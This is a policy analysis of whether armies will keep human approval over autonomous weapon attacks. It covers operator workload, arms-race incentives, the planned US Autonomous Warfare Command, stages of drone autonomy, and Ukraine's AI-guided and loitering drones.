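The estimate also counts attention spent steering a robot round a rock the same as attention spent deciding whether to kill someone. This difference matters as autonomy improves. If better navigation raised neglect time to 870 seconds, the formula would give 30 robots. But if each robot found a possible target every ten minutes and a proper check took 60 seconds, the 30 robots would create three minutes of checking every minute. The operator could check targets for at most ten robots, even if she did nothing else.

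Once human approval becomes the bottleneck, better navigation no longer helps. The army can hire two more operators, cut each check to 20 seconds, leave 20 robots idle, or let the robots fire without approval.

Research suggests that operators struggle to manage even a few drones at once. Singer reports that controlling two drones instead of one cut performance by an average of 50%. If that figure is for each drone, adding the second produced no overall gain. He also quotes a NATO study that called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious". Those findings are from 2009 or earlier, and software now does more of the flying, but that doesn't mean people have become quicker at judging targets.

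### Fear that the opponent will go first

The disadvantage of requiring human approval also depends on what the enemy does. Suppose two drone forces are fighting, the side that strikes first usually wins, and approval adds ten seconds. If both sides require approval, the delay gives neither an advantage. If only one side drops it, that side gains ten seconds. If both drop it, neither gains time over the other, and both risk unsupervised errors. Each side might prefer that both keep approval, but neither wants to be the only one that does.

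A British defence official, quoted by Semafor from the Financial Times, warned that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." This is difficult to check for a particular adversary because a weapon that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. Each side therefore has to guess, and a cautious planner will assume that the other side's weapons don't wait for approval.

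The argument holds only if an army gains more by saving ten seconds than it loses to errors an operator would have stopped. If unsupervised drones hit enough of their own side's vehicles, an army does better by keeping human approval, whatever its opponent chooses. Even an adversary who cares nothing for civilians has reason to avoid those losses.

### Thomas Adams's prediction

Adams (2001), a retired Army colonel, described several of these pressures together in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal. Adams expected weapons to become "too fast, too small, too numerous" and the battlefield too complex for people to direct. In the passages that Singer quotes, people first become supervisors who step in when a system malfunctions. Then the speed and confusion of combat take even that role out of "human space", the part of war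 that human senses can follow. Adams thought the technology was leading somewhere people might not want to go but were probably "unable to avoid".

He also suggested that, after the transition, future generations may regard tactical warfare as "properly the business of machines", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Adams could be right even if no general wants to drop human approval. One general might buy a better radar, another might add drones without adding operators, and a third might allow attacks without approval when communications are jammed. Each choice can be sensible, but together they leave nobody in a position to approve an attack.

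However, such predictions have tended to be premature. In 2000 a US Senate committee set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft would fly without crews within ten years, which did not happen. Singer cites a 2005 US Joint Forces Command report predicting that autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. Twenty years later, according to the ICRC, people were still watching almost all autonomous weapons in real time. Herr (2015) notes in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* that analysts were already predicting in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat. These predictions could still come true, but the delays suggest that armies have more control over the pace than "unable to avoid" implies.

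People could also lose control while still on the battlefield. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect teams in which machines direct people, and reject the idea that autonomous weapons will simply replace soldiers. We therefore couldn't tell whether Adams was right by counting the humans left in a unit.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." By "process" he meant buying and fielding equipment, not approving attacks.

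The Autonomous Warfare Command is still being planned, and an interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable the team issued on 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

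Congress could slow this down. The National Law Review says the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and Congress may need to pass legislation to grant the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. Vincent, however, writes that the command itself needs authorisation from Congress. A Senate committee has proposed its own Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with more limited purchasing powers.

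Funding for the new autonomous command is also uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported in October that the start-up funds depended on a budget reconciliation bill that might not pass. By late November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* described the prospects of a $350 billion defence reconciliation bill as hitting a dead end before Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the annual defence authorisation bill was doubtful. As a fallback, the Pentagon's November memo provides that Hegseth can delegate authorities he already has if Congress doesn't act.

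The mission statement that Vincent quotes emphasises weapons that are cheap, numerous and quick to adapt, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost you. The statement doesn't require anyone to drop human approval, but the cost goal creates pressure to do so because operators are part of the cost of a cheap drone. According to the National Law Review, the Army has also ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. That term doesn't specify whether a person must approve each shot.

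The pressure to drop human approval will depend largely on how the Pentagon tests these systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which Project Agincourt's leaders promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity. If the scorers count only targets hit per hour, waiting for approval will lower a drone's score, but a drone that waits may score better if they also count wrong targets and friendly losses.

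### What commanders stand to lose

Commanders have an interest in keeping people involved because they can't safely move their own troops without knowing where their weapons will strike. Semafor quotes a senior American special operations officer who said troops must be "careful" that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

Scharre argues that the potential damage from a malfunction depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon runs before somebody corrects it. If a faulty weapon attacks something every 30 seconds and its crew needs five minutes to notice and stop it, it can make ten wrong attacks. An alert operator who must approve each attack can stop the weapon before the first one.

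Every copy of a program also has the same faults. If 200 drones each have an independent 1% chance of attacking a friendly vehicle, they will make two wrong attacks on average. The average is the same if they share a 1% chance of a fault that makes all of them do so, but then the losses come all at once and could wreck a unit. Scharre calls this the risk of mass fratricide. An enemy could cause it deliberately by hacking the drones or learning what triggers them. In 2016 he could still write that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", but the danger of shared faults has since grown with the number of drones.

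Fear of friendly fire can outweigh the pressure to act quickly, at least for a while, as it did when the US Air Force restricted Patriot in 2003.

This is a stronger argument for human control than for approving each attack. Deveraux thinks the debate focuses too much on the moments after launch, because by then people have already designed the weapon, given it a mission and decided where and when to use it. He wants the Pentagon to certify the people who plan these attacks, restrict the types of target and the situations in which the weapons can be used, and investigate mishaps. A commander who sends drones to attack only tanks, for one hour, in a valley with no friendly forces nearby, may feel sufficiently in control without approving anything further.

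Such limits work less well when friends, enemies and civilians are in the same valley, or when the situation changes after launch. An operator who approves each attack can then use information that nobody had when the mission began. But she is a safeguard only if she catches errors. If her approval is nominal, it delays the attack and adds little protection, and the commander may reasonably question the need for it.

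Faster software doesn't have to push the operator out of the decision. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* acknowledges that the demand for speed may remove people from many procedures, but cites Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation". Both points can hold if machines speed up the parts that are computation. If software cuts identification from 40 seconds to 10 and the deadline stays the same, the operator gains 30 seconds to think. Scharre recommends dividing the work this way wherever possible, with automation providing speed and a person providing judgement. The operator keeps the extra time only if her commander uses it for checking rather than for more attacks.

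### Too slow or merely costly

Human approval is too slow when a person needs more time to judge the target than is left to launch. In other cases approval is possible, but it takes money or staff, or leads to missed opportunities.

| Situation | If the weapon waits for approval | Kind of limit | Alternative to dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten missiles approach a ship | Some may hit | Physical, if the ship had no earlier warning | Approve the defence against the whole raid |
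| A drone loses its link before it reaches a truck | It cannot attack | Physical for late approval only | Mark the truck before the link fails |
| A sniper fires at a robot | The sniper may escape | Cost | Aim automatically and let a person fire |
| Thirty drones share one operator | Most of them wait | Cost | Add operators or use fewer drones |
| Software proposes 1,000 buildings in a day | Many wait until later | Cost | Add reviewers or discard weak proposals |

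The staff and time that human approval requires can decide whether an army keeps it. An outnumbered army may have no spare operators, and its commanders could reasonably conclude that waiting for approval will lose them the battle. But dropping approval would still be a choice, with possible errors to weigh on both sides, and it would be misleading to call it inevitable.

Whether proper human approval is possible also depends on decisions made years earlier. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes and each target takes 60 seconds to check, a thousand drones need 100 operators. If an army buys the thousand drones but trains only 20 operators, its commander will be unable to get proper approval for every target because the army didn't train the other 80.

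## By what steps does a supervised weapon become an autonomous one?

The usual prediction is that armies will hand over control gradually, though an army could remove human approval with a single order. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, predicted this gradual change early on. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Four… three… two… one… I am now authorized to use physical force!*, he warned that remotely controlled drones were already gaining the ability to patrol and find targets. Next, people would only grant permission, and they might then prove too slow even for that. The Engineer's *Developing autonomous fighting machines* quotes him expecting operators to get "snapshots with the occasional chance of veto".

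### Six stages of a handover

An army might use small armed drones against supply trucks on a road behind enemy lines. Each drone carries a camera and an explosive. At first, a pilot flies it by remote control, finds a truck on the video, decides to attack it and steers the drone into it. But a pilot can watch only one screen, gets tired, and overlooks trucks parked under trees, so the army has good reasons to let software search the video too.

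The software now draws a box around anything shaped like a vehicle. It does much of the detection, while the pilot still decides what each object is and whether to attack. As the army flies more drones, the software draws more boxes, and most of them turn out to contain tractors or wrecks. The pilots ask for software that can sort the objects.

At the third stage, the software proposes targets for approval. It labels one vehicle a military truck, ranks it above the others and recommends an attack. The operator decides whether to accept the target, and probably won't look at the other vehicles. The weak point is now the flight, because jamming may cut the video after the operator approves the attack and before the drone arrives.

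So the army adds machine guidance. The operator marks the truck, and the drone follows it and strikes without further help. She still chooses the individual truck, but she may be unable to call off the drone if a bus pulls up alongside. Since the drone can now recognise and follow a truck unaided, waiting for somebody to mark one starts to seem like a waste of time, especially when a convoy will be under cover in two minutes.

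Under a veto, the drone picks a truck, starts its attack, and hits the truck unless the operator stops it. The veto still requires a radio link and an operator who is paying attention. If jamming often blocks the link, or operators hardly ever press stop, the commander may come to think the veto takes up equipment and people for little benefit.

Finally, the crew releases drones into an area with orders to attack a class of target, such as any military truck on a ten-kilometre stretch of road between two and four in the morning. The drones handle everything after launch. People decide the area, hours, class of target, number of drones and whether to launch.

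The biggest change comes between guidance and veto, when people stop choosing individual targets. The order of the earlier stages is loose, because an army can add guidance to any of them. An operator who finds, checks and marks a truck herself uses more judgement than one who approves the software's proposals, even though her drone is a stage further along.

### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey's scale, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), deals only with the human decision. Sharkey judged each level by whether it leaves a person able to deliberate.

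| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Nearest stage in the drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Remote control or highlighting |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Proposals |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable | Proposals |
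| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Veto |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable | Release into an area |

Sharkey's scale has no separate level for machine guidance, because it covers only who picks the target and starts the attack. But his ideal, level 1, also requires a quick way to call off an attack, so a drone that nobody can recall would fall short of it even if a person found its target.

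The American directive and the ICRC's definition both treat a weapon as autonomous only at levels 4 and 5, but Sharkey rejects level 3 as well. People have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, and he argues that a lone suggestion from a computer encourages the fast one, which favours whatever answer is on offer and neglects missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until somebody looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. Choosing from a list of targets requires some comparison, though Sharkey warns that people may just take the top one if the program ranks them.

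The evidence doesn't justify such a firm verdict on level 3. Sharkey cites Mary Cummings's research on redirecting Tomahawk missiles, in which people became less accurate when the computer was wrong. The students in Cummings and Guerlain's study also did worse when the computer was wrong, but the aid made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. West Point cadets, who were better at recognising aircraft, followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians did. Whether approval of single targets works seems to depend on who approves, how well they know the task and how long they have.

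Sharkey's objection to level 4 is stronger because it depends less on experiments. When the operator can only veto an attack, it goes ahead if the operator is unsure, which Sharkey thinks undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He is less convincing when he blames the Patriot shootdowns on a fast veto, since the crew that hit the Tornado apparently chose to fire.

Other writers have adapted the scale. In the version that Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use, a level 4 program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it and abort the attack. This supervisor may have to stop an attack that has already begun, whereas Sharkey's operator has a short time to object beforehand. The difference can be large because some weapons fire very quickly. The Phalanx ship gun fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises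 ethics concerns*, so it fires 150 rounds if a supervisor takes two seconds to stop it.

Sources define even the familiar labels differently. When a person approves a target that a program has chosen, *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) classes this as "on the loop", while Scharre calls it "in the loop". ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* points out that "in the loop" could even cover "programming a weapon for a mission".

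### Where real weapons fit

Real weapons haven't gone through these stages in order, and several started near the autonomous end. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended ships against missiles since 1980, has long been able to fire unless a person stops it. Its software is simple. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), it checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. It engages only objects within a set range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. Guns of this type seldom carry equipment for identifying friendly aircraft.

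SIPRI assumes that guns like the Phalanx normally fire unless a person vetoes it, because they are the last line of defence, but it found little public information about the rules. Bode and Watts, however, quote a British defence minister who said in 2014 that a person must authorise a Phalanx to fire. Navies may use the gun differently, or the minister may have counted switching on the automatic mode as authorisation. A Pentagon review of the 1991 Gulf War records that the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett automatically fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

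Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun intended for the South Korean border, is harder to classify. In *The South Korean Sentry*, Velez-Green (2015) described as reliable the reports that it could fire by itself unless a human vetoed the shot. In one of the first reports, from 2007, the leader of Samsung's design team said that a human "should" make the final decision about shooting. Velez-Green took this to imply that the robot could make that decision, which is a lot to infer from one word. Samsung denied that the gun could fire by itself, and its spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire" at people they detect. Velez-Green accepted that the conflicting reports left the question open.

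Accounts also conflict on where the guns were deployed. Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* reported that South Korea had put a robot with remotely controlled weapons in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. SIPRI states that South Korea never deployed the SGR-A1 there, because the armistice bans weapons in the zone, but tried it in Afghanistan and Iraq before retiring it. None of these accounts describes an SGR-A1 shooting at anyone by itself.

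Velez-Green also argued that South Korea would be safer if operators could veto the gun's shots than if they had to approve them, because attackers could come in waves at several points along a 250-kilometre line, faster than a few remote operators could approve shots. He thought the danger to innocent people was small because the zone has no civilians in it, and he reported that Samsung had programmed the gun to treat any human there as an enemy. He accepted that a veto might come too late to save the first people the gun shot by mistake.

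Everyone in the zone may not be an enemy. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008) reports that South Korea halted an earlier plan to replace some border guards with sensors and armed robots after a year of tests, because the sensors couldn't reliably detect refugees or North Korean troops trying to cross. If refugees do cross, a gun that treats everyone as hostile will eventually shoot one.

That plan reverted to human guards, and a later Korean gun also moved back toward human control. *Killer robots* (2016), a reprinted BBC article, says the manufacturer DoDAAM built its Super aEgis II with an automatic firing mode, then added safeguards at customers' request. But StrategyPage (2020) reports that DoDAAM can alter most of those safeguards if a customer wants automatic fire, and that it is unclear whether the gun has ever fired on people in that mode. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to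 Decide Who Lives or Dies?* reports that DoDAAM claims to have sold more than 30 of the guns abroad.

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, was autonomous from the start. After launch, it circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its list. The crew chooses the area, the time and the kinds of radar, but nobody approves the individual attack. Because the Harpy has no approval step to switch off, every combat launch would be an autonomous attack. Detailed public accounts of such launches are scarce.

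The Harpy was on sale in the 1990s, before the United States first fired missiles from remotely piloted Predator drones in 2001. Its manufacturer later produced the Harop, which sends video to an operator who can choose the target or call off the attack. The policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says that humans usually approve attacks by loitering munitions, although some of these weapons appear able to attack without approval.

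The US Air Force is still testing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that the Air Force ordered two designs into production in June 2026, wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and calls the first ones semi-autonomous. In October, an F-22 pilot gave one of the jets "high-level tactical directives" in flight, and its software carried them out. A directive to attack a particular aircraft would put the jet at the guidance stage, while an order to clear a sector of enemy aircraft could put it at the last stage.

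Hindustan Times describes experiments with these jets but no combat use. The Air Force is buying the software separately from the airframe, and one jet has switched between two companies' programs mid-flight. A software update alone could therefore change how much the jet does on its own.

Some weapons fire without human approval because nobody could give it in time. Active protection systems on tanks shoot at incoming anti-tank missiles, and all 17 models that SIPRI identified operate entirely on their own. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. On an uncrewed vehicle, Israel's Trophy system doesn't need a person to approve each shot, but published details suggest that it shuts down if it loses contact with the remote operator.

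### Changing the rule and changing the practice

An army can move from one stage to another formally or in practice. In a formal change, someone alters a mode, an order or a piece of software, as when the commander of the ammunition depot described earlier switches the gun from consent to veto one evening. The change has a date, and someone can be asked about it. In a practical change, the rule stays the same, but the operator comes to approve alerts with little or no checking. The depot operator studies each alert for a minute in January, ten seconds in June and two seconds in December, and no document records when she stopped supervising.

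An air defence crew may formally have to approve each engagement, but Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed this becomes, in practice, a time-limited veto. Several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Rapier, can reportedly go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds. Bode and Watts ask how much anyone can deliberate in that time.

However, these systems react in six seconds only in automatic mode. A crew that must consent may have longer if the threat is further away. Even if a hurried operator judges equally badly under consent and veto, the rule matters when she does nothing, as it would if the depot operator dozed off.

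The formal rules and actual practice can therefore change at different times. If operators have been approving everything for months, formally replacing their approval with a power to veto will make little difference on an ordinary day. A commander can also restore supervision without changing the rules, by giving reviewers twice as long to decide. Outsiders mostly see the formal rules. A defence ministry can truthfully announce that a person approves every attack even as operators stop checking what they approve.

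### How good performance could remove the supervisor

Practical change might also lead to formal change through a feedback loop. The machine performs well, so its supervisors check it less, find fewer errors and refuse few proposals. Somebody then cites the small number of refusals, which resulted from the supervisors' inattention, as proof that approval is redundant, and the army drops it.

The only well-documented step is that people check a system less when it performs well. Most of the evidence comes from outside armed forces, mainly from experiments like the 1993 flight simulation, which didn't test people whose job is to approve attacks.

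Supervisors who check the machine's proposals less seem almost certain to refuse fewer of them, as long as they refuse only after finding something wrong. But a supervisor who distrusts the machine might refuse without checking. To measure this in an armed force, researchers would need records of proposals, refusals and checking times, which armed forces rarely publish.

The claim that a low refusal rate leads armed forces to remove human approval is an inference, because none appears to have publicly given that reason. Patriot comes fairly close, since the US Army was confident in the system after the 1991 Gulf War and later made automatic engagement the default. But ballistic missiles had given the Army a separate reason to use that mode. Yuval Abraham's sources said that the Israeli army adopted Lavender's lists after checking a sample by hand. The army disputes their account. In both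 cases apparent success came before looser supervision, but neither account mentions refusals.

### What an approval rate can show

A low refusal rate also does not prove that human approval is redundant. Suppose supervisors receive 1,000 proposals, approve 980 and refuse 20, and all 20 refused proposals were wrong. The approval rate is 98% whether the machine made only those 20 errors or many more that the supervisors missed.

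| Machine is right | Wrong proposals | Wrong proposals refused | Wrong proposals approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 95% of the time | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 90% of the time | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Suppose supervisors refuse 2% of a machine's recommendations, and every refusal is correct. They catch every error if the machine is right 98% of the time, but miss 60% of its errors if it is right 95% of the time. Their catch rate is the refusal rate divided by the machine's error rate. The army can read the refusal rate from its logs, but it may not know the error rate in the field, and without it the army can't work out the catch rate.

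Real supervisors also refuse some correct proposals, which makes the approval rate even less informative. If the machine is right 98% of the time and bored supervisors refuse 20 of 1,000 proposals at random, they will stop an average of 0.4 wrong ones and reject 19.6 correct ones. Supervisors with a 98% approval rate could therefore be catching every error or almost none.

In all three rows of the table, dropping approval would let through 20 more wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals, so none of them shows that approval is redundant. Whether preventing those attacks is worth the delay depends on who would die in them and what the army loses by waiting. Careful supervisors of a very accurate machine should approve nearly everything, so a high approval rate is not the proof of rubber-stamping that some critics take it to be.

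To tell the cases apart, somebody has to recheck approved proposals using independent evidence. If the machine is right 95% of the time, 30 of the 980 approved proposals are wrong, so a thorough recheck of 200 would find about six errors. If the machine is right 98% of the time, the same recheck would find none.

### Has air defence lowered the standard?

The feedback argument concerns one weapon and its supervisors, while Bode and Watts consider what governments come to accept. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and studied several accidents in detail. They argue that successive upgrades have moved crews from active control to passive supervision, and that an unspoken norm has emerged that a very small human role is appropriate. They fear that this norm will weaken attempts to write "meaningful human control" into international law. Roff and Moyes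 (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, leave open how far current practice should shape future expectations, given that control over existing weapons is already limited.

The best evidence for Bode and Watts's argument comes from opponents of autonomous weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on such weapons, wrote that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". If even campaigners accept a gun that fires unless somebody stops it, the standard for human control may already have slipped. But the campaign accepted these systems because they operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions rather than people, and have a human override. Accepting the Phalanx for those reasons doesn't imply accepting a drone that hunts people in a town.

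The history of other weapons also suggests that accepting a human veto as sufficient control in air defence did not quickly lower the standard for every weapon. Engineers built the first automatic air-defence system during the Second World War, and such systems later spread to at least 89 countries. Yet in 2017 SIPRI could find only three models of robotic sentry gun, and it identified ten countries with active protection systems on their tanks. The United States had pioneered active protection but had never formally fielded it, partly because of the danger to civilians and friendly troops. IEEE Spectrum likewise reported that robotic weapons under almost constant human control vastly outnumbered highly autonomous ones.

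This doesn't refute Bode and Watts, because low standards can't make a technology spread if it doesn't work. Software can recognise a missile from its speed and path, but it has much more trouble with a tank in a wood or a man with a rifle. Armies may have kept people in charge of those targets mainly because the software was poor. If so, the decades since 1980 are a weak test of the argument, and a better test would be what armies do once software can find such targets reliably.

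Bode and Watts also acknowledge that they relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and didn't observe the systems in use. Rules of engagement are often secret, so public sources may not reveal that crews seldom use a system's automatic mode. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what air defences can do than of how crews use them, and it is even weaker evidence of what governments consider acceptable. The British minister they quote presented the Phalanx as one of a few exceptions to the practice of having people find every target. An exception can become a precedent, but the clearest sign of that would be governments citing ships' guns to justify giving people only a veto over attacks on humans.

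## How far has the shift gone in the war in Ukraine?

By late 2026 both armies in Ukraine routinely used drones that steer themselves into a target a person has chosen, and both had tried drones that choose their own targets. Ukrainian soldiers and officials mostly attribute the change to jammed radio links and a shortage of pilots, not to growing trust in software. Much of what outsiders know about the latest developments comes from Ukrainian officials, companies that sell the technology, and wreckage.

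### Jamming and the end of the flight

At first, pilots flew small attack drones by radio all the way to the target, and could pull away if a truck turned out to be an ambulance. But Hindustan Times reports that both armies jam signals at the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching a target.

Last-mile autonomy lets a drone finish an attack on a target the pilot has already marked, even after losing its link to the pilot. Militarnyi's *FPV drones with autonomous guidance system emerge in Ukraine* describes an early video from two Ukrainian brigades in which the guidance system locked on to a target, Russian jamming cut the link, and the drone hit the target anyway. In 2024 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said the armed forces were already receiving several dozen domestically made AI systems.

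When a drone locks on from further away, the pilot's decision has to remain right for longer if jamming then cuts the link. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones' target-recognition range had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers those distances in 15, 50 and 100 seconds. The pilot may also mark the target from further away, when it looks smaller on her screen.

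### The fibre-optic alternative

Drone operators can counter jamming without letting software steer the end of the flight. They can use a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and can't be jammed. The pilot sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment, so a cable can preserve human control better than the radio link it replaces.

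Russia was the first to use cable drones at scale. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, found that Russian developers were putting cables on cheaper drones to strike at longer ranges. They had also reportedly introduced cable drones that relay signals for other drones, extending their reach to as much as 60 kilometres. In 2025 Russia began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones pass on each other's signals. It relied on them more after SpaceX cut off its troops' unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026.

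Ukraine put more of its effort into on-board software. Both armies faced heavy jamming, but for a time they favoured different solutions, some of which, such as cables, kept a pilot in control. A drone controlled by cable has to carry the cable and can't fly beyond its end. Cables also don't help an army that is short of pilots.

### When pilots are scarce

Drone pilots have become targets themselves. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, which uses Ukraine to discuss how much human control of military AI is realistic, describes attacks well behind the front by an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon. According to the article, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, though one brigade's losses don't establish a typical rate. The article also puts Ukrainian front-line units at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength and cites the then defence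 minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave.

"Sometimes we have more drones than operators," a Ukrainian drone specialist named Honchar told The Washington Times (2025). Last-mile autonomy slightly eases the shortage of operators. If an operator flies ten drones a day and two hit, a device that doubles the hit rate adds as many hits as a second operator would.

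Fedorov, who held office for about six months until July 2026, wanted to take pilots off the battlefield. According to The Cipher Brief, his first aim was to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, and his ultimate aim was full autonomy. Flying from a distant city protects the pilot, but it requires a longer link and as many pilots as before. A drone that finds its own target avoids both problems, and because it sends no signals to its crew, it doesn't reveal their location.

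| Method | Works under jamming | Effect on the need for pilots | Who chooses the individual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control from near the front | Often not | None | Pilot |
| Radio control from far away | Often not | Protects pilots but needs as many | Pilot |
| Fibre-optic cable | Yes | None | Pilot |
| Last-mile autonomy | Yes, after the drone locks on | Fewer pilots per hit, if it raises the hit rate | Pilot |
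| Release into an area | Yes, if the drone can also navigate by itself | Removes the pilot after launch | Software |

Fedorov presented the last step as a choice. Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* summarises an interview in which he said robots and drones should fight "wherever possible" because this would save soldiers' lives. In a later interview, which appears in Spanish in Prensa Libre's *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, he said his greatest worry was that Russia would be first to build fully autonomous drones with no communication links. Fedorov, who had been in a position to act on this worry as defence minister, thought regulation should come after Ukraine had gained the advantage.

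### How many drones use AI guidance

In June 2025, the evidence still suggested that the shift had not gone far. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, written for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) described a race to build drones that might one day rely less on operators and get round jamming. In the war's fourth year, Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't reliably hit moving targets.

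By September 2026 several manufacturers had guidance modules that could steer a drone into a moving vehicle on a test range without the pilot's help. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, describes a trial of modules from seven companies. Each drone flew 2 kilometres, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and had to hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six passed, and the ministry's testers recommended their products for purchase.

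The pass mark was fairly low. A drone that hits 60% of the time would have about a 65% chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts. The ministry's description mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. Still, the trial shows progress since Euromaidan Press reported trouble with moving targets.

The ministry also announced that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number. *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that the ministry's total for all successful drone strikes rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. If AI-guided strikes rose tenfold over the same months, their share of the total rose about fivefold.

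AI-guided strikes could still be almost any share of the total. If AI guided 100 successful strikes in January, ten times as many would be 0.5% of June's total, but if it guided 10,000, the share would be half. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* reports that the ministry's long-term goal is to equip every drone at the front with such technology, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-powered drones. These numbers show a large effort to spread the technology, but not how many attacks depend on it.

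The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called the TFL-1 that adds a camera and target lock to other companies' drones. According to Hindustan Times, the company claims the module starts at $150, adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone, and raises the hit rate two to five times. A fivefold increase is possible only for pilots whose hit rate was 20% or lower without the module.

The ministry's trial doesn't test the claim, because it had no comparison group of pilots flying without guidance and the ministry didn't name the companies that took part. But the module would be worth buying even if the company greatly exaggerated. Suppose a drone costs $1,000 and hits 20% of the time, so each hit costs $5,000. If the module adds $150, it pays for itself once the hit rate reaches 23%.

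### Drones that search an area

None of those figures is a count of autonomous weapons, because a person still marks the target in last-mile autonomy. The Hornet, a loitering munition that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes, is the best candidate for autonomous attacks in large numbers. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away, then use AI to direct them on to targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

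Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in three months, according to an unnamed defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Rozouvan describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of autonomous "detection, tracking, and engagement".

Neither account establishes whether a person approves each strike. If the Hornet sends pictures home and waits for someone to accept the target, it is a long-range version of last-mile autonomy; otherwise it is an autonomous weapon. The ministry says a human still decides on each strike, but that could mean approving a particular truck or just launching the drone. Even if only 1% of those 10,000 Hornets chose their targets without approval, there would be about 100 autonomous attacks, far more than the publicly known cases.

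Accounts also differ on how much human control is involved in Ukraine's interceptor drones, which ram or blow up incoming attack drones. According to The Cipher Brief, the Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. But Outlook India (2026) reports that the defence ministry said in June that the operator of a new generation of interceptors selects the target and gives the order, and the drone then does most of the rest. The two accounts may describe different models or modes.

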